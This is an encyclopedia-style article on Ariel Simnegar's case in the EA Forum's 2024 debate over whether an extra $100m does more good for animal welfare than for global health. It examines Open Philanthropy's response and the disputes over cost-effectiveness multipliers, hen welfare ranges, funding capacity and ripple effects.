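# Ariel Simnegar in the EA Forum's 2024 Debate on Animal Welfare and Global Health

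## The debate week and Simnegar's dispute with Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of them argue on the EA Forum, a public discussion site, often about how to divide donations between global health charities and animal welfare groups. The global health charities include the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets in poor countries. The animal welfare groups work mostly for farmed animals, for instance through cage-free campaigns, which press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

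From 7 to 13 October 2024, the Forum held a debate week on the statement "It would be better to spend an extra $100m on animal welfare than ..." Toby Tremlett (2024) set out the rules in *Announcing Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week (Oct 7-13)*. Logged-in users voted by placing their avatars on a slider from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with their usernames showing. They could attach a short explanation, which also appeared as a comment in a discussion thread where others could reply. Anyone could see the distribution of votes, even before voting.

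Tremlett defined the two causes broadly. Animal welfare meant any intervention mainly meant to raise the wellbeing of animals or reduce their suffering, and global health meant the same for humans, so a voter who preferred work on economic growth to bed nets could count growth as global health. Users did not have to be neartermists (people who give priority to beings alive now or soon) to take part. They were to imagine the money as a new $100 million trust that its managers could spend at once or over any period they liked, with only its purpose left to decide. The timing matters because Tremlett estimated all donations to farmed animal advocacy in the United States at about $91 million a year, so spending the whole trust on animal welfare there within a year could more than double that total.

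Tremlett put a November 2023 post, *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, first on the reading list and mentioned signs that it had already moved Forum users towards favouring animal welfare. Its writer, Forum contributor Ariel Simnegar, works as a quantitative researcher at a hedge fund and is "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate.

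### The 2023 case for a majority

Simnegar addressed the 2023 post to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. By Simnegar's count, Open Philanthropy had given an average of 17 per cent of its neartermist money each year to animal welfare and the rest to other neartermist causes. Simnegar wanted the animal welfare share to grow over several years until it approached a majority.

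Simnegar's argument starts from Open Philanthropy's own research. In 2016 the funder concluded that if the interests of animals are at least 1 to 10 per cent as important as those of humans, animal welfare looks like an extraordinary cause, possibly one that dominates the others. In 2021 it gave the research group Rethink Priorities $315,500 to study moral weights, partly to help it set priorities across causes. Rethink later published welfare ranges, which estimate how intensely a species can feel good or bad compared with humans. Simnegar combined these with estimates of what cage-free campaigns achieve, and put the campaigns about 1,000 times ahead of the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. Simnegar argued that Open Philanthropy, having paid for the research, should act on it or explain why not.

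Most of the post then deals with ways to avoid this conclusion. Rethink's figures are based on hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, and unitarianism, the view that a unit of welfare matters equally whatever species has it. A funder could reject either view, but Simnegar replied that this would not be enough to change the conclusion. If pleasure and pain make up only 1 per cent of what matters, a multiplier of 1,000 falls to 10, which still favours animals. If a unit of human welfare counts 100 times as much as a unit of a hen's, simply because it is human, the multiplier also falls to 10.

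The arithmetic is right for each discount alone, but together they divide 1,000 by 10,000, which makes global health ten times better. Simnegar accepted that a combination of discounts could remove animal welfare's advantage. Simnegar's example was a 1 per cent weight on pleasure and pain with a tenfold preference for humans, which cancels it exactly. The starting figure is also weak because it describes the average campaign. Simnegar allowed that the next campaigns might be ten times less effective, which would reduce the multiplier to 100. A hundredfold preference for humans would then be enough on its own to make the two causes equal, so the claim that the conclusion survives such a preference depends on using the average.

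Much therefore depends on Simnegar's case that discounts this large are implausible. Simnegar argued against giving pleasure and pain a tiny weight by citing research on human patients, which found that extreme pain lowers health-related quality of life by 41 per cent and that people with chronic musculoskeletal pain would accept a one-in-five chance of death for a four-in-five chance of a cure. People who would take that risk plainly treat pain as more than 1 per cent of what matters. Simnegar also argued against a large premium for being human by considering the properties that might justify one and looking for a person who lacks each. Infants are not much more intelligent than adult chickens, and terminally ill children will never become so. If Danes turned out to descend from some other hominid, nobody would care about them a thousand times less.

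Cases like these count heavily against a premium of 1,000. Simnegar thought the same critique would also apply to combinations of milder views, which is harder to accept. Someone might weigh a person's pain ten times as heavily as a hen's, doubt that hens feel as intensely as Rethink estimates, and expect the next campaign to achieve less than the last. These are fairly ordinary opinions, and together they can remove most of the gap.

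Simnegar also offered a less philosophical version of the argument. Simnegar's premises are that an injury probably hurts a chicken about a third as much as a similar injury hurts a person, and that preventing extreme suffering can sometimes come before friendship or love. If $5,000 can either spare 50,000 hens a year of serious suffering or give one person a lifetime of love and friendship, then helping the hens looks like the better use by orders of magnitude. This version is easier to follow, but it uses the same inputs, since the one-third and 50,000 figures come from the research that a sceptic would question.

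### The smaller claim about the next $100 million

The debate statement is a much weaker claim than the 2023 post's. Raising Open Philanthropy's animal share from 17 per cent to half would roughly triple it, which is justified only if animal work remains a better use of money than global health throughout the increase. The debate statement concerns marginal spending, the next dollars given what donors already spend. A person can accept it and still think the current division of the whole budget is about right or should shift by a few points.

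Simnegar (2024), in *The Marginal $100m Would Be Far Better Spent on Animal Welfare*, opened the debate-week case with this distinction, observing that most critics of the 2023 post had granted the smaller claim. Carl Shulman was unmoved by Rethink's research but still favoured animal welfare at the margin because so few donors fund it. Hamish McDoodles preferred to weigh species by neuron count, and still found animal charities an order of magnitude ahead. Because both had rejected the method behind the figure of 1,000, their agreement is stronger evidence than another endorsement from someone who accepted it.

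Some voters read the slider the same way. On the debate's second day, Howard (2024) called it "pretty one sided" in *What are the strongest arguments for the side you voted against*. Howard explained that a strong vote for animals meant supporting moving a chunk of money now, without committing to the view that animal welfare would always be more effective. Simnegar told one commenter that if trillions of dollars were at stake, it would be wrong to spend everything on animals, and that much of the money should go to global poverty and economic growth.

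### Open Philanthropy's reply

Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, had replied to the 2023 post in its comments. She explained that Open Philanthropy had not focused on comparing the two causes directly. It had a separate rough bar for grants in each cause, and staff tried to equalise returns within each. They were unsure whether they should also equalise returns between the two, and planned to think about it the following year.

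Oehlsen then said that Open Philanthropy put the gap between marginal animal and human opportunities "within one order of magnitude, not three", and regarded one order of magnitude as well within the margin of error. The later argument depends on this estimate. To show how strong Simnegar's multiplier of 1,000 was, Oehlsen said it implies that moving a chicken from unreformed to reformed farm conditions for 0.85 of a year, about ten months, is worth a year of human life.

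Part of the disagreement was about how much animal grants achieve on farms. Open Philanthropy judged the marginal animal grant to be about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the Rethink Priorities estimate behind Simnegar's figure, because funders had already taken many of the strongest opportunities between 2016 and 2023. That adjustment lowers Simnegar's figure from 1,000 to 200. Oehlsen gave a range with a top of 10, so the remaining assumptions must lower the figure by another factor of at least 20. Oehlsen named two of these assumptions. Open Philanthropy used lower moral weights than Rethink's, based partly on earlier work by Luke Muehlhauser, and it assumed a narrower range between the best and worst experiences than the calculation Simnegar had borrowed from Vasco Grilo, a Forum writer.

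How the factor of 20 divides between them is unknown. When Simnegar asked whether Open Philanthropy would reveal its moral weights, Oehlsen declined to share precise numbers because the funder was highly uncertain about them and did not want readers to trust them too much. Oehlsen said it might publish more but did not promise what or when.

### What Simnegar inferred from the wording

A year later Simnegar reconsidered the phrase about one order of magnitude. Simnegar reasoned that if Open Philanthropy believed global health was ahead, Oehlsen could have written that global health looked better by up to that much. Since Oehlsen did not, Simnegar thought it plausible, as the Forum user James Özden had suggested, that even Open Philanthropy's estimates favoured animals at the margin.

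This is weak evidence on its own. "Within one order of magnitude" is consistent with a multiplier of 8 in favour of either animals or people, and a funder still reviewing its figures has reasons not to state the direction. The context supports Simnegar more than the silence does. Oehlsen was contrasting the estimate with the gap in Simnegar's post, which put animals ahead by three orders of magnitude, so the natural reading is a smaller gap in the same direction. In a second comment, Oehlsen attributed "the 2 orders of magnitude" between the two sides to a combination of assumptions. Subtracting two orders of magnitude from Simnegar's three still leaves animals ahead by one. If Open Philanthropy had believed that global health was ahead, the two sides would have differed by more than three.

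The inference is therefore a reasonable reading of the central estimate, but it does not show that Open Philanthropy believed animals were the better marginal use of money. Oehlsen said that the error was at least as large as the gap, and that staff had not tested their frameworks for consistency in such comparisons. Simnegar claimed only that the inference was plausible, which is about what the text supports.

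Simnegar had a second complaint that was meant to hold even if the inference failed. Simnegar asked why Open Philanthropy funded global health about six times as much as animal welfare when the two causes were so close. But a ratio of total budgets is very weak evidence about the value of the next dollar. A funder that equalised marginal returns could still be right to split its money six to one, because global health has more large programmes to fund and might absorb six times as much before its returns fell to the common level. The complaint works only if animal welfare is ahead at the margin, which was the point in doubt. If it is ahead, even by a factor of three, money should move until the gap closes, whatever the size of the existing budgets.

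With the estimates unpublished, outsiders could not settle this, and Simnegar repeated three questions from the 2023 post:

- How much weight does Open Philanthropy give to pleasure and pain, as opposed to other goods?
- Precisely how much more does it value a unit of human welfare than a unit of an animal's, just because the first belongs to a human, and how does it arrive at that figure?
- How would its views have to change for it to put animal welfare first within neartermism?

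Simnegar acknowledged that Open Philanthropy owed nobody an answer. Oehlsen had partly answered the last question. Oehlsen expected Open Philanthropy to adjust its allocation, after giving programme staff good notice, if it became confident that it should equalise returns between the causes and that the differences were large. The only answer to the other two questions was the remark that Open Philanthropy's moral weights were lower than Rethink's.

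### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy had a principled reason not to rank everything on one scale. It practises worldview diversification, which means dividing money among several moral outlooks it finds plausible. In its 2016 essay on the approach, which Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's name since November 2025) keeps online, the funder chose to put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible, rather than follow its single best guess and give to only one category.

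In a comment on *The Marginal $100m Would Be Far Better Spent on Animal Welfare*, a user whom Grilo addressed as David objected that the whole point of these separate budgets was to discourage the comparison Simnegar was making. David argued that the uncertainties are so wide that the division depends on differences in moral outlook, which better data will not resolve. David noted that this objection applied to the theme of the debate week as much as to Simnegar's comparison.

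Grilo answered that anyone who divides money between two causes compares them, at least implicitly, and should do so openly so that others can correct the reasoning. David had pointed out that some moral views put fellow humans first. Grilo asked why one should stop there, since family and friends are closer still and nobody concludes that Moskovitz and Tuna should spend their fortune on theirs. That reply works against moral views based on closeness, but not against the view that all humans matter equally and more than animals do, which is probably the more common reason for preferring global health.

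David then made a better version of the objection. He argued that the exchange rate an observer can calculate from Open Philanthropy's budget is a by-product of people with different values and risk tolerances dividing up the money. Nobody at the funder need believe that a hen's suffering is worth exactly that much, so Simnegar has no belief to refute. This explains why the funder might have no exact figure for how it weighs human against animal welfare, but the implied rate remains open to criticism. The funder still needs some rule for how much each outlook receives, and the claim that several views are plausible is compatible with a six-to-one split, an even one, or a majority for animals.

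Oehlsen's comments also don't fully fit David's account. A funder convinced that the causes couldn't be compared would be unlikely to estimate the gap between them, or to say that it might one day equalise their returns.

Simnegar did not reject diversification. The 2024 post gives it as one reason to spend on neartermist causes at all, when the whole budget might otherwise go to longtermism, which gives priority to effects on the far future. If separate budgets can protect neartermist causes from losing their funding to longtermism, someone can ask why they may not also protect global health from losing its funding to animal welfare. The 2023 post gives a partial answer. Open Philanthropy had given a majority of its longtermist budget to reducing risks from artificial intelligence in 2017, 2019 and 2021, although thoughtful people disputed whether the risk was real. Simnegar saw no reason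 why controversy should prevent a majority for animals when it had not prevented one for artificial intelligence. The comparison shows that the funder had no general rule against large bets on disputed causes, but it does not settle whether humans and animals belong in one budget.

The philosopher Richard Chappell raised the same point, though he was more sympathetic to global health. In *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, Chappell (2024) supported worldview diversification but thought that Open Philanthropy's list of outlooks, with one neartermist view that included animals and another that covered only humans, poorly justified its grants. He thought large support for traditional global health charities needed a different rationale to hold up against rivals in animal welfare and the far future.

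The funder has since restated its position in terms closer to David's. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four outlooks, including a Global Health and Wellbeing worldview and an Animal-Inclusive one, and describes such outlooks as often incommensurable, with no obvious shared scale for measuring them. It acknowledges that this is a controversial philosophical stance, and that dividing money by the credibility of each outlook means failing to maximise impact by any single standard. It also concedes much of Simnegar's case, saying that for anyone who thinks animal suffering matters even a little, work against factory farming could seem vastly more cost-effective than global health programmes. The statement gives no numerical weights or budget shares, and Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for balancing the outlooks. It says it might choose differently if it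 came to believe that one outlook overwhelmingly dominates, but does not specify how large a lead that would require.

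## How much more good a dollar does for animals

On the third day of the debate, in Tremlett's *Discussion thread* (2024), Simnegar put animal welfare at 100 to 1,000 times better than global health on the margin. The size of this multiplier matters even to a donor who only wants to know which cause is ahead, because someone can disagree with several of the assumptions behind a multiplier of 1,000 and still favour animals, while one or two disagreements can reverse the result if the multiplier is 35.

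### From hours of pain to a multiplier

Simnegar explained the figure most fully to UriKatz, a voter who suspected that utilitarianism with very big numbers was again producing weird conclusions. UriKatz wanted a better theory of animal suffering, and asked how developed a brain must be before its suffering matters and whether some differences in kind override any difference in quantity.

Simnegar replied with two estimates. The Welfare Footprint Project, a research group, counts the hours animals spend in four grades of pain: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. It estimates that a hen kept in an aviary (a type of cage-free barn) instead of a conventional cage avoids at least 275 hours of disabling pain, 2,313 of hurtful pain and 4,645 of annoying pain over her laying life.

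The other estimate is Rethink's welfare range for chickens, which is about a third of a human's. The researchers reached it by looking for traits that might indicate how intensely a species feels. This does not really answer UriKatz, because a welfare range puts all suffering on one scale and so assumes that human suffering isn't so different in kind that it can't be compared with animal suffering.

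Simnegar went straight from these two estimates to a multiplier of about 1,000. The Forum user titotal filled in the missing steps in *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*, posted on 14 October 2024, the day after the debate ended. The calculation uses disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy human life lost:

1. Cage-free campaigns between 2005 and 2018 cost $57 million and won promises covering 310 million hens at a time. If companies keep 64 per cent of the promises and each lasts 15 years, a dollar moved about 42 hens out of cages.
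2. Later campaigns will probably achieve less, so titotal cut this by 40 per cent, to about 25 hens.
3. The pain that each hen avoids is worth about 0.24 DALYs, before any adjustment for species.
4. Multiplying by the welfare range of 0.332 gives the equivalent of about 2,000 human DALYs per $1,000.
5. The Against Malaria Foundation averts about 20 DALYs per $1,000, so the campaigns are about 100 times as cost-effective.

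The third step requires an exchange rate between pain and healthy life. Rethink equated a year of disabling pain with the loss of 2 to 10 years of healthy life, and a year of hurtful pain with the loss of at most a quarter of a year. Disabling pain therefore accounts for about 80 per cent of the hen's gain, although it takes up few of the hours. In the thread, emre kaplan, whose animal welfare work EA donors fund, called this comparison the core question. Rethink had set its rates by matching descriptions of animal pain to the disability weights of human illnesses, and kaplan wanted a much longer study by biologists and health experts.

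### Why the estimates ran from 35 to 1,500

titotal had begun this work during the debate, in the comments on *The Marginal $100m Would Be Far Better Spent on Animal Welfare*. There titotal pointed out that Rethink's own figures were far below 1,000. A report by Laura Duffy, then at Rethink, implied that cage-free campaigns were about 60 times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, and the default settings of Rethink's online calculator implied 35. Both used the same source for hens per dollar as the estimate Simnegar had quoted, and the same welfare ranges.

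Simnegar answered that the figure of 1,000 came from Vasco Grilo's analysis. The calculator had come out about two weeks before the 2023 post, which Simnegar had been working on for seven months, and Simnegar had not thought to compare the two. Simnegar tentatively guessed that the gap arose because Grilo gave severe pain very high weights, or because Rethink had allowed for later campaigns achieving less. Simnegar found Grilo's weights intuitive but accepted that reasonable people might not, and was open to revising the multiplier. Simnegar added that every comparison still put animals "orders of magnitude" ahead, though a multiplier of 35 is only about one and a half orders of magnitude.

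titotal's post supported both guesses. Grilo's pain weights were roughly ten times Rethink's, and Grilo had made no reduction for later campaigns. Those two changes would raise titotal's 100 to about 1,700, close to the 1,500 that Grilo reported. titotal traced the figure of 60 to an apparent error. Duffy's model gave caged hens a longer laying life than cage-free hens but did not add any hours of pain, so it spread the same suffering over more time and made cages look milder. A Rethink researcher replied that this was the more conservative choice, could not say whether it was deliberate, and thought titotal's alternative sensible. titotal could not explain the 35 and suspected that the calculator's default inputs were wrong.

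The upper half of Simnegar's range therefore depends heavily on how bad severe pain is. Under Grilo's assumptions, 0.864 seconds of excruciating pain cancels out a day of healthy life, while Rethink's weights imply that it takes about 15 minutes. Grilo argued that 15 minutes would leave the day clearly bad overall. That is plausible, but it supports a weight somewhat higher than Rethink's, not necessarily one a thousand times higher. With Rethink's pain weights, Grilo's estimate for a programme that stuns shrimp before slaughter fell from 43,500 times GiveWell's top charities to 49 times.

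Given Rethink's welfare range, a multiplier of about 100 is easier to defend, but it could be too low or too high. Grilo thought the global health figure should be halved, because GiveWell's top charities save a life for about $5,000 and each life is worth about 51 DALYs. That gives about 10 DALYs per $1,000 and doubles the multiplier to 200. However, the 40 per cent cut for later campaigns was a guess. If the marginal grant instead achieves a fifth of the average, as Open Philanthropy believes, the multiplier falls from 100 to about 33. Making both changes gives about 67.

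More recent work does not much change the estimated number of animals affected per dollar. *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland* examines five programmes, including cage-free and broiler campaigns, and estimates that they affect about 32 years of farmed animal life per dollar. titotal's estimate of 25 hens per dollar, each living about 1.3 years in better conditions, comes to almost the same total. The match may be partly luck, since the Polish estimate covers several species and only one group in one country, but it does not suggest that the older estimate was far too high.

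### How bad a cage is

The pain estimates are more vulnerable. The Welfare Footprint Project estimates that a caged hen spends 323 hours in distress because she cannot nest, compared with 16 hours for a cage-free hen. The project classifies this distress as disabling pain. The difference of 307 hours is larger than the total net reduction in disabling pain, which is 275 hours, so a cage-free hen spends 32 more hours than a caged hen in disabling pain from all other sources combined.

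Neither Simnegar nor titotal tested what happens if this grade is wrong. If being unable to nest belongs only in the "hurtful" grade, the gain per hen at Rethink's rates would be about 0.04 DALYs instead of 0.24, and the multiplier would fall from 100 to about 16. Hens go to some trouble to reach a nest, which is evidence that they want one badly, but much weaker evidence that lacking one hurts as much as the injuries and illnesses that share its current grade.

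In June 2026, matthes attacked the case more directly in *animal welfare has an evidence problem*, arguing that the evidence on whether cage-free systems improve hens' lives overall is mixed. One study of a commercial American farm found that aviary hens had stronger bones and behaved more naturally, but suffered more aggression and foot injuries and died at more than twice the rate of caged hens. A 2021 analysis of over 6,000 flocks in 16 countries had concluded that the difference in deaths disappears as farmers gain experience, but matthes found that most of its datasets comparing the two systems showed more deaths without cages. matthes also objected that the Welfare Footprint Project's result comes mostly from deprivation of natural behaviour, and that its count leaves out chronic fear of violence from other hens.

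Death rates are an incomplete measure of welfare, and matthes acknowledged that a shorter life could be a better one. But this criticism goes further than titotal's, because if the gain per hen could be close to zero or even negative, there may be no welfare range that produces a large multiplier. It counts against cage-free campaigns more than against animal welfare as a cause. matthes wanted donors to spend more on animals, starting with research into what helps them, and the debate's $100 million could have paid for that research.

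### How low the welfare range can go

Simnegar told UriKatz that the conclusion did not depend on Rethink's figure. Simnegar wrote that the multiplier would be on the order of 10 even with a welfare range of 0.001, and that weighting species by neuron count would also leave the campaigns ahead by an order of magnitude.

The first of these claims is wrong on Simnegar's own numbers. Lowering the welfare range from a third to 0.001 divides it by 333, so a multiplier of 1,000 becomes 3. Nobody in the exchange did this calculation. The table repeats it for the other estimates and for the ratio of neurons, since one human has as many as about 390 chickens.

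| Starting estimate | Range of 1/3 | Neuron count (1/390) | Range of 0.001 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grilo | 1,510 | 12 | 4.5 |
| Simnegar | 1,000 | 7.7 | 3 |
| titotal's replication | 100 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Duffy's report | 60 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rethink's calculator | 35 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Any figure below 1 puts global health ahead. Simnegar's claim about neurons is roughly right if one starts with Grilo's estimate or Simnegar's own, but it fails for the other three. titotal's own calculation, with slightly different neuron counts, put cage-free campaigns close to the Against Malaria Foundation, at 17 DALYs per $1,000 against 20. Campaigns for broilers, chickens raised for meat, did worse. They were about ten times as cost-effective as the Foundation with Rethink's welfare range, but only about a tenth as cost-effective with neuron counts.

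Simnegar supported the claim about neurons by citing Hamish McDoodles's concession that animal charities still came out an order of magnitude ahead. McDoodles had first found a multiplier of about 700 using Rethink's welfare range. He then divided by 100 to allow for neurons, wrote 0.7 by mistake, and concluded that human charities won. He conceded when another commenter pointed out that the answer was 7. His calculation used the average campaign with no reduction for later ones, and assumed that cages reduce a hen's welfare by half, a number he called totally made up. titotal's more cautious inputs account for the whole difference between 7 and a tie. McDoodles still thought it would be silly to base huge funding decisions on Rethink's analyses alone.

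His concession is therefore weaker evidence than Simnegar took it to be. Carl Shulman's concession is unaffected, since it rested on how few donors fund animal welfare. But that kind of judgement only supports the claim that a dollar does more good for animals. It isn't evidence that the dollar does 100 times as much.

Simnegar had cited McDoodles to Joseph_Chu, who weighed species by neuron count and preferred global health. Three days later Chu responded with a calculation that counted the descendants of each person saved. This raised the estimate from one life per $5,000 to nearly ten, and put global health slightly ahead. JackM replied that where parents choose their family size, they often have one fewer child later if an earlier one is saved, so the population hardly grows. Chu's calculation also erred in favour of hens by counting a year in a better barn as a whole extra year of chicken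 life. Without the descendants, and with titotal's figure of 0.24 DALYs per hen, spending on hens does more good, by a factor of less than two.

Weighting animals by neuron count makes a dollar do about as much good for animals as for humans, but participants disagreed about whether to use neuron counts. The user MichaelStJules cited Rethink's objections, chiefly that there is no good evidence that more neurons mean more intense feeling. Chu defended neuron counts as a rough proxy for how much information a brain processes, since more processing may allow more complex emotions and memories that compound suffering over time. MichaelStJules thought that if neurons matter at all, each additional one probably matters less. Using the square root of the neuron ratio, one option he mentioned, makes a hen's weight about a twentieth of a human's and titotal's multiplier about 15.

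A threshold is more informative than Simnegar's claim that the result holds for almost any weight. With a multiplier of 100, a dollar does more good for hens as long as their welfare range is more than about 1/300 of a human's. With a multiplier of 33, the threshold rises to about 1/100, the low end of the 1 to 10 per cent that Open Philanthropy gave in 2016. Many people who doubt Rethink's estimate of one-third would still put hens above both thresholds.

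### Trades that voters would accept

Jeff Kaufman, who thinks most animals probably do not have experiences that matter morally, argued in Tremlett's thread that weights can easily be many orders of magnitude below Rethink's. For example, anyone who values one person above all the bees in a hive is already three orders of magnitude below Rethink's figure for bees. The user CB replied that people who reject Rethink's weights often pick a number by intuition, and that this number conveniently tends to require no change in their behaviour.

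In an exchange with Simnegar, Josh Piecyk held that any comparison that leads to significantly more money going to animals than to people must undervalue people. Simnegar asked whether this meant humans were infinitely more valuable than animals, so that preventing one person's paper cut should come before sparing a trillion dogs from being boiled alive. Piecyk said no, and guessed that a human life might be worth 100,000 or 1,000,000 hens moved out of cages.

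Simnegar then estimated how many hens the same money could help. Past campaigns had improved between 9 and 120 years of hens' lives per dollar. At that rate, the $5,000 that saves a human life would improve 45,000 to 600,000 hen-years, or the lives of 30,000 to 400,000 hens at 1.5 years each. This range overlapped with Piecyk's, but on further thought Piecyk raised the number of hens considered equivalent to one human life to between 1 and 3 million.

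This looks like the habit CB had complained about, although the bottom of the new range was the top of the old one. Piecyk also gave reasons for the change, including the good that a person who survives may do for others, and expected to revise these views after reading more. The new range still requires a very large number of hens per human life. If a human life is worth 50 DALYs and each hen gains 0.24, then 100,000 hens per life implies that a hen's welfare counts for about 1/480 of a human's, which is not far from the neuron ratio. Three million implies about 1/14,000. Someone can hold that view, but discomfort with the alternative is not enough to justify it.

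People's intuitions can also go wrong because they misstate the trade. JDBauman, who was torn between the causes, described the choice as averting one DALY or providing 40 hen-years in cage-free conditions. By the estimates above, 40 hen-years cost about a dollar and averting a DALY costs at least $50, so the choice is actually between one DALY and well over 1,000 hen-years.

NickLaing, who was also undecided, rejected the hedonism that Rethink assumed in its figures, and thought human experience might be richer and more intense than animals' by many orders of magnitude. In response, Simnegar cited Bob Fischer, who wrote Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*. Fischer argued that even someone who is not a hedonist should probably grant that pleasure and pain make up at least 10 per cent of welfare, so rejecting hedonism should not reduce Rethink's weights by more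 than a factor of ten.

Laing agreed, but the argument answers only half of the objection. It limits how much other goods, such as friendship or achievement, can reduce the importance of pain. If human pain is itself far more intense than a hen's, the welfare range is wrong even for a hedonist. A tenfold reduction to correct for hedonism also takes titotal's multiplier from 100 to 10, and a second tenfold reduction would make the causes equal. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, another debate-week post, takes a similar position. It finds a multiplier above 100 very credible if Rethink's weights are right, but doubts the hedonism behind them.

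Laing told Simnegar that hedonism was only one of several choices by Rethink that had favoured animals. Laing's *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* identifies four such choices and argues that each raised the animals' weights, sometimes by at least an order of magnitude, but does not claim that any of them was necessarily mistaken. One reply objected that this could not show the weights were too high unless Laing had a reason to think that chickens feel pain much less intensely than humans, that neuron counts are a good proxy, or that there is a principled way to discount the evidence from behaviour.

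The reply is right that a series of choices can all favour animals and all be correct. Laing's point still affects how confident anyone should be, because errors in several of these choices would multiply. In a later post, *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?*, Laing proposed that a new group start almost from scratch. It would include sceptics about animal sentience and exclude anyone who had worked directly on Rethink's project.

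## Objections about spending capacity, economic growth and the far future

Even if the multiplier for past cage-free campaigns is well-founded, animal groups might not be able to use another $100 million equally well. Several voters had this doubt despite accepting most of the case for animals, and others thought the comparison left out the most important effects.

### Room for more money

JDBauman doubted that anyone knew how to expand effective animal work beyond its current funding gaps, which JDBauman put in the low tens of millions of dollars. Simnegar answered in Tremlett's thread that the trust could add, say, $10 million a year for ten years. Simnegar did not expect this money to do substantially less good than what donors would otherwise spend over that decade.

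Howard made the same point. He called the worry a bit of a red herring because spending $5 million to $10 million a year would add at most 5 per cent to the roughly $200 million he thought animal groups already received. But spending more slowly solves only part of the problem. An extra $10 million a year fits easily if JDBauman meant that groups could absorb tens of millions more each year. If, instead, tens of millions was the total value of good projects still waiting for money, the trust would fund them all in two or three years and then need new ones. Simnegar also used present spending as the benchmark, which assumes that it is good.

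The user abrahamrowe, who had worked on corporate campaigns for several years, voted strongly for animals because the money could wait while groups built up their capacity, but would have strongly opposed spending it all within two years. By the last day of the debate, abrahamrowe was more pessimistic, writing that existing groups could not handle even their current $200 million well. abrahamrowe thought most of that money was probably doing less good than it would at GiveWell's top charities, although the best animal work was incredibly cost-effective. Mo Putera suggested projects big enough to absorb the money, such as advance commitments to buy meat alternatives. abrahamrowe replied that most of these ideas could be tried on a small scale first, and saw no reason to expand a charity a thousandfold before it had shown donors it was cost-effective.

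This is an insider's judgement without supporting figures, but it is more damaging than JDBauman's objection. Patience helps if good groups need time to grow, but it helps less if donors cannot tell which groups are good.

David, commenting on Simnegar's 2024 post, explained why returns from funding lobbying groups might fall. He said the effect of another $100,000 is easier to predict for bed nets than for a lobbying group. Small groups go for quick wins, but as they grow, they run out of companies willing to talk to them and meet stronger opposition. He thought extra lobbying could even do harm if it worried the meat industry enough. Bed nets have diminishing returns too, since they do less good where malaria is rarer, but he considered that decline more predictable.

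Adam Shriver raised a similar concern in the thread, that a $100 million campaign might provoke $200 million of meat advertising. CB replied that cost-effectiveness estimates already include the cost of overcoming companies' resistance. But those estimates reflect only the resistance that past campaigns met, which may be a poor guide to how the industry would respond to a larger movement.

However, according to emre kaplan's figures in the thread, the number of caged hens in France fell by 10 million in the 20 years to 2017, when Open Philanthropy began funding work there, and by 20 million in the next seven years. The average yearly fall was almost six times as large after 2017. Other things also changed in France over that time, so the funding cannot explain all of the difference, but the figures suggest that the movement had not run out of companies to persuade.

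Diminishing returns are unlikely to reverse the result alone, because the multiplier is so large. The user calebp expected that animal groups could spend $100 million over ten years at more than half the cost-effectiveness of the current marginal dollar. Even the cautious multiplier of 33 would still be about 16 if halved, and it would have to fall by 97 per cent to make the two causes equal. Diminishing returns could reverse the result if combined with a much lower welfare range, or if abrahamrowe is right that the typical animal grant is already worse than bed nets.

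### Chappell's case for ripple effects

Richard Chappell accepted that animal welfare is clearly the better cause if the aim is simply to reduce suffering, but he argued for global health in a debate-week post on ripple effects. If nearly all the value at stake lies in the far future, he argued, the suffering that each cause prevents in the next few years is a poor guide to which is better, and donors should look for benefits that compound. Moving a hen out of a cage improves her life, but she will not pass the benefit on. A child who survives malaria can grow up to work, raise a family and help other people, who may do the same in turn.

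The argument's main strength is that it does not depend on how a hen's pain compares with a person's, so global health might still be the better choice even if Rethink's welfare ranges are exactly right. It is also a reason someone might prefer broad health programmes to projects aimed directly at the far future, which may have a higher expected value but can easily achieve nothing. Chappell regarded a growing, healthier population as a general-purpose resource, useful whatever problems came next.

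Chappell did not think this settled the vote. He was also moved by the possibility, which he thought very unlikely, that cheap lab-grown meat might improve human values at a decisive moment in history. He put himself close to the centre of the slider and wrote in *Richard Y Chappell's Quick takes* (2024) that he felt slightly uncomfortable to find himself on the animal side.

Simnegar first replied that population and economic growth are not obviously good once their effects on animals are counted. Simnegar's 2024 post cites a loss of wildlife since 1970, a nearly tenfold rise in the number of farmed fish since 1990, and Brian Tomasik's estimate that each dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation reduces invertebrate populations enough to prevent 10,000 years of invertebrate life. More farmed fish probably means more suffering, but fewer wild animals could be good or bad, depending on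 what their lives are like. Simnegar concluded that the long-term effects of global health work were too uncertain to judge, and that work such as humane slaughter was more robustly good.

Simnegar wrote that climate change and land use had contributed to the loss of 69 per cent of wildlife, but a commenter pointed out that the Living Planet Index, the source of the number, does not measure that. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, reproduces the index makers' description from their 2022 report. The index averages the trends in monitored vertebrate populations, and that edition covered 31,821 populations of 5,230 species. An average decline of 69 per cent across populations does not establish how many animals disappeared.

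The average change across populations can differ greatly from the change in the total number of animals. In an example from the news site Science Norway, a black rhino population in Tanzania fell from about 3,800 to 160 between 1980 and 2017, while one in Botswana grew from 30 to 50. The simple average of the two changes is a fall of about 15 per cent, although the total number of rhinos fell by about 95 per cent. An average can also make losses look more widespread than they are. In a later edition of the index the average decline was 73 per cent, but Our World in Data notes that around half of the populations were stable or growing.

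The commenter thought the mistake did not affect Simnegar's conclusion. This is right about the direction of the argument, which requires only that some large effects on animals, such as the rise in fish farming, are hard to add up. But without the 69 per cent figure, Simnegar has no measure of how many wild vertebrates growth has affected.

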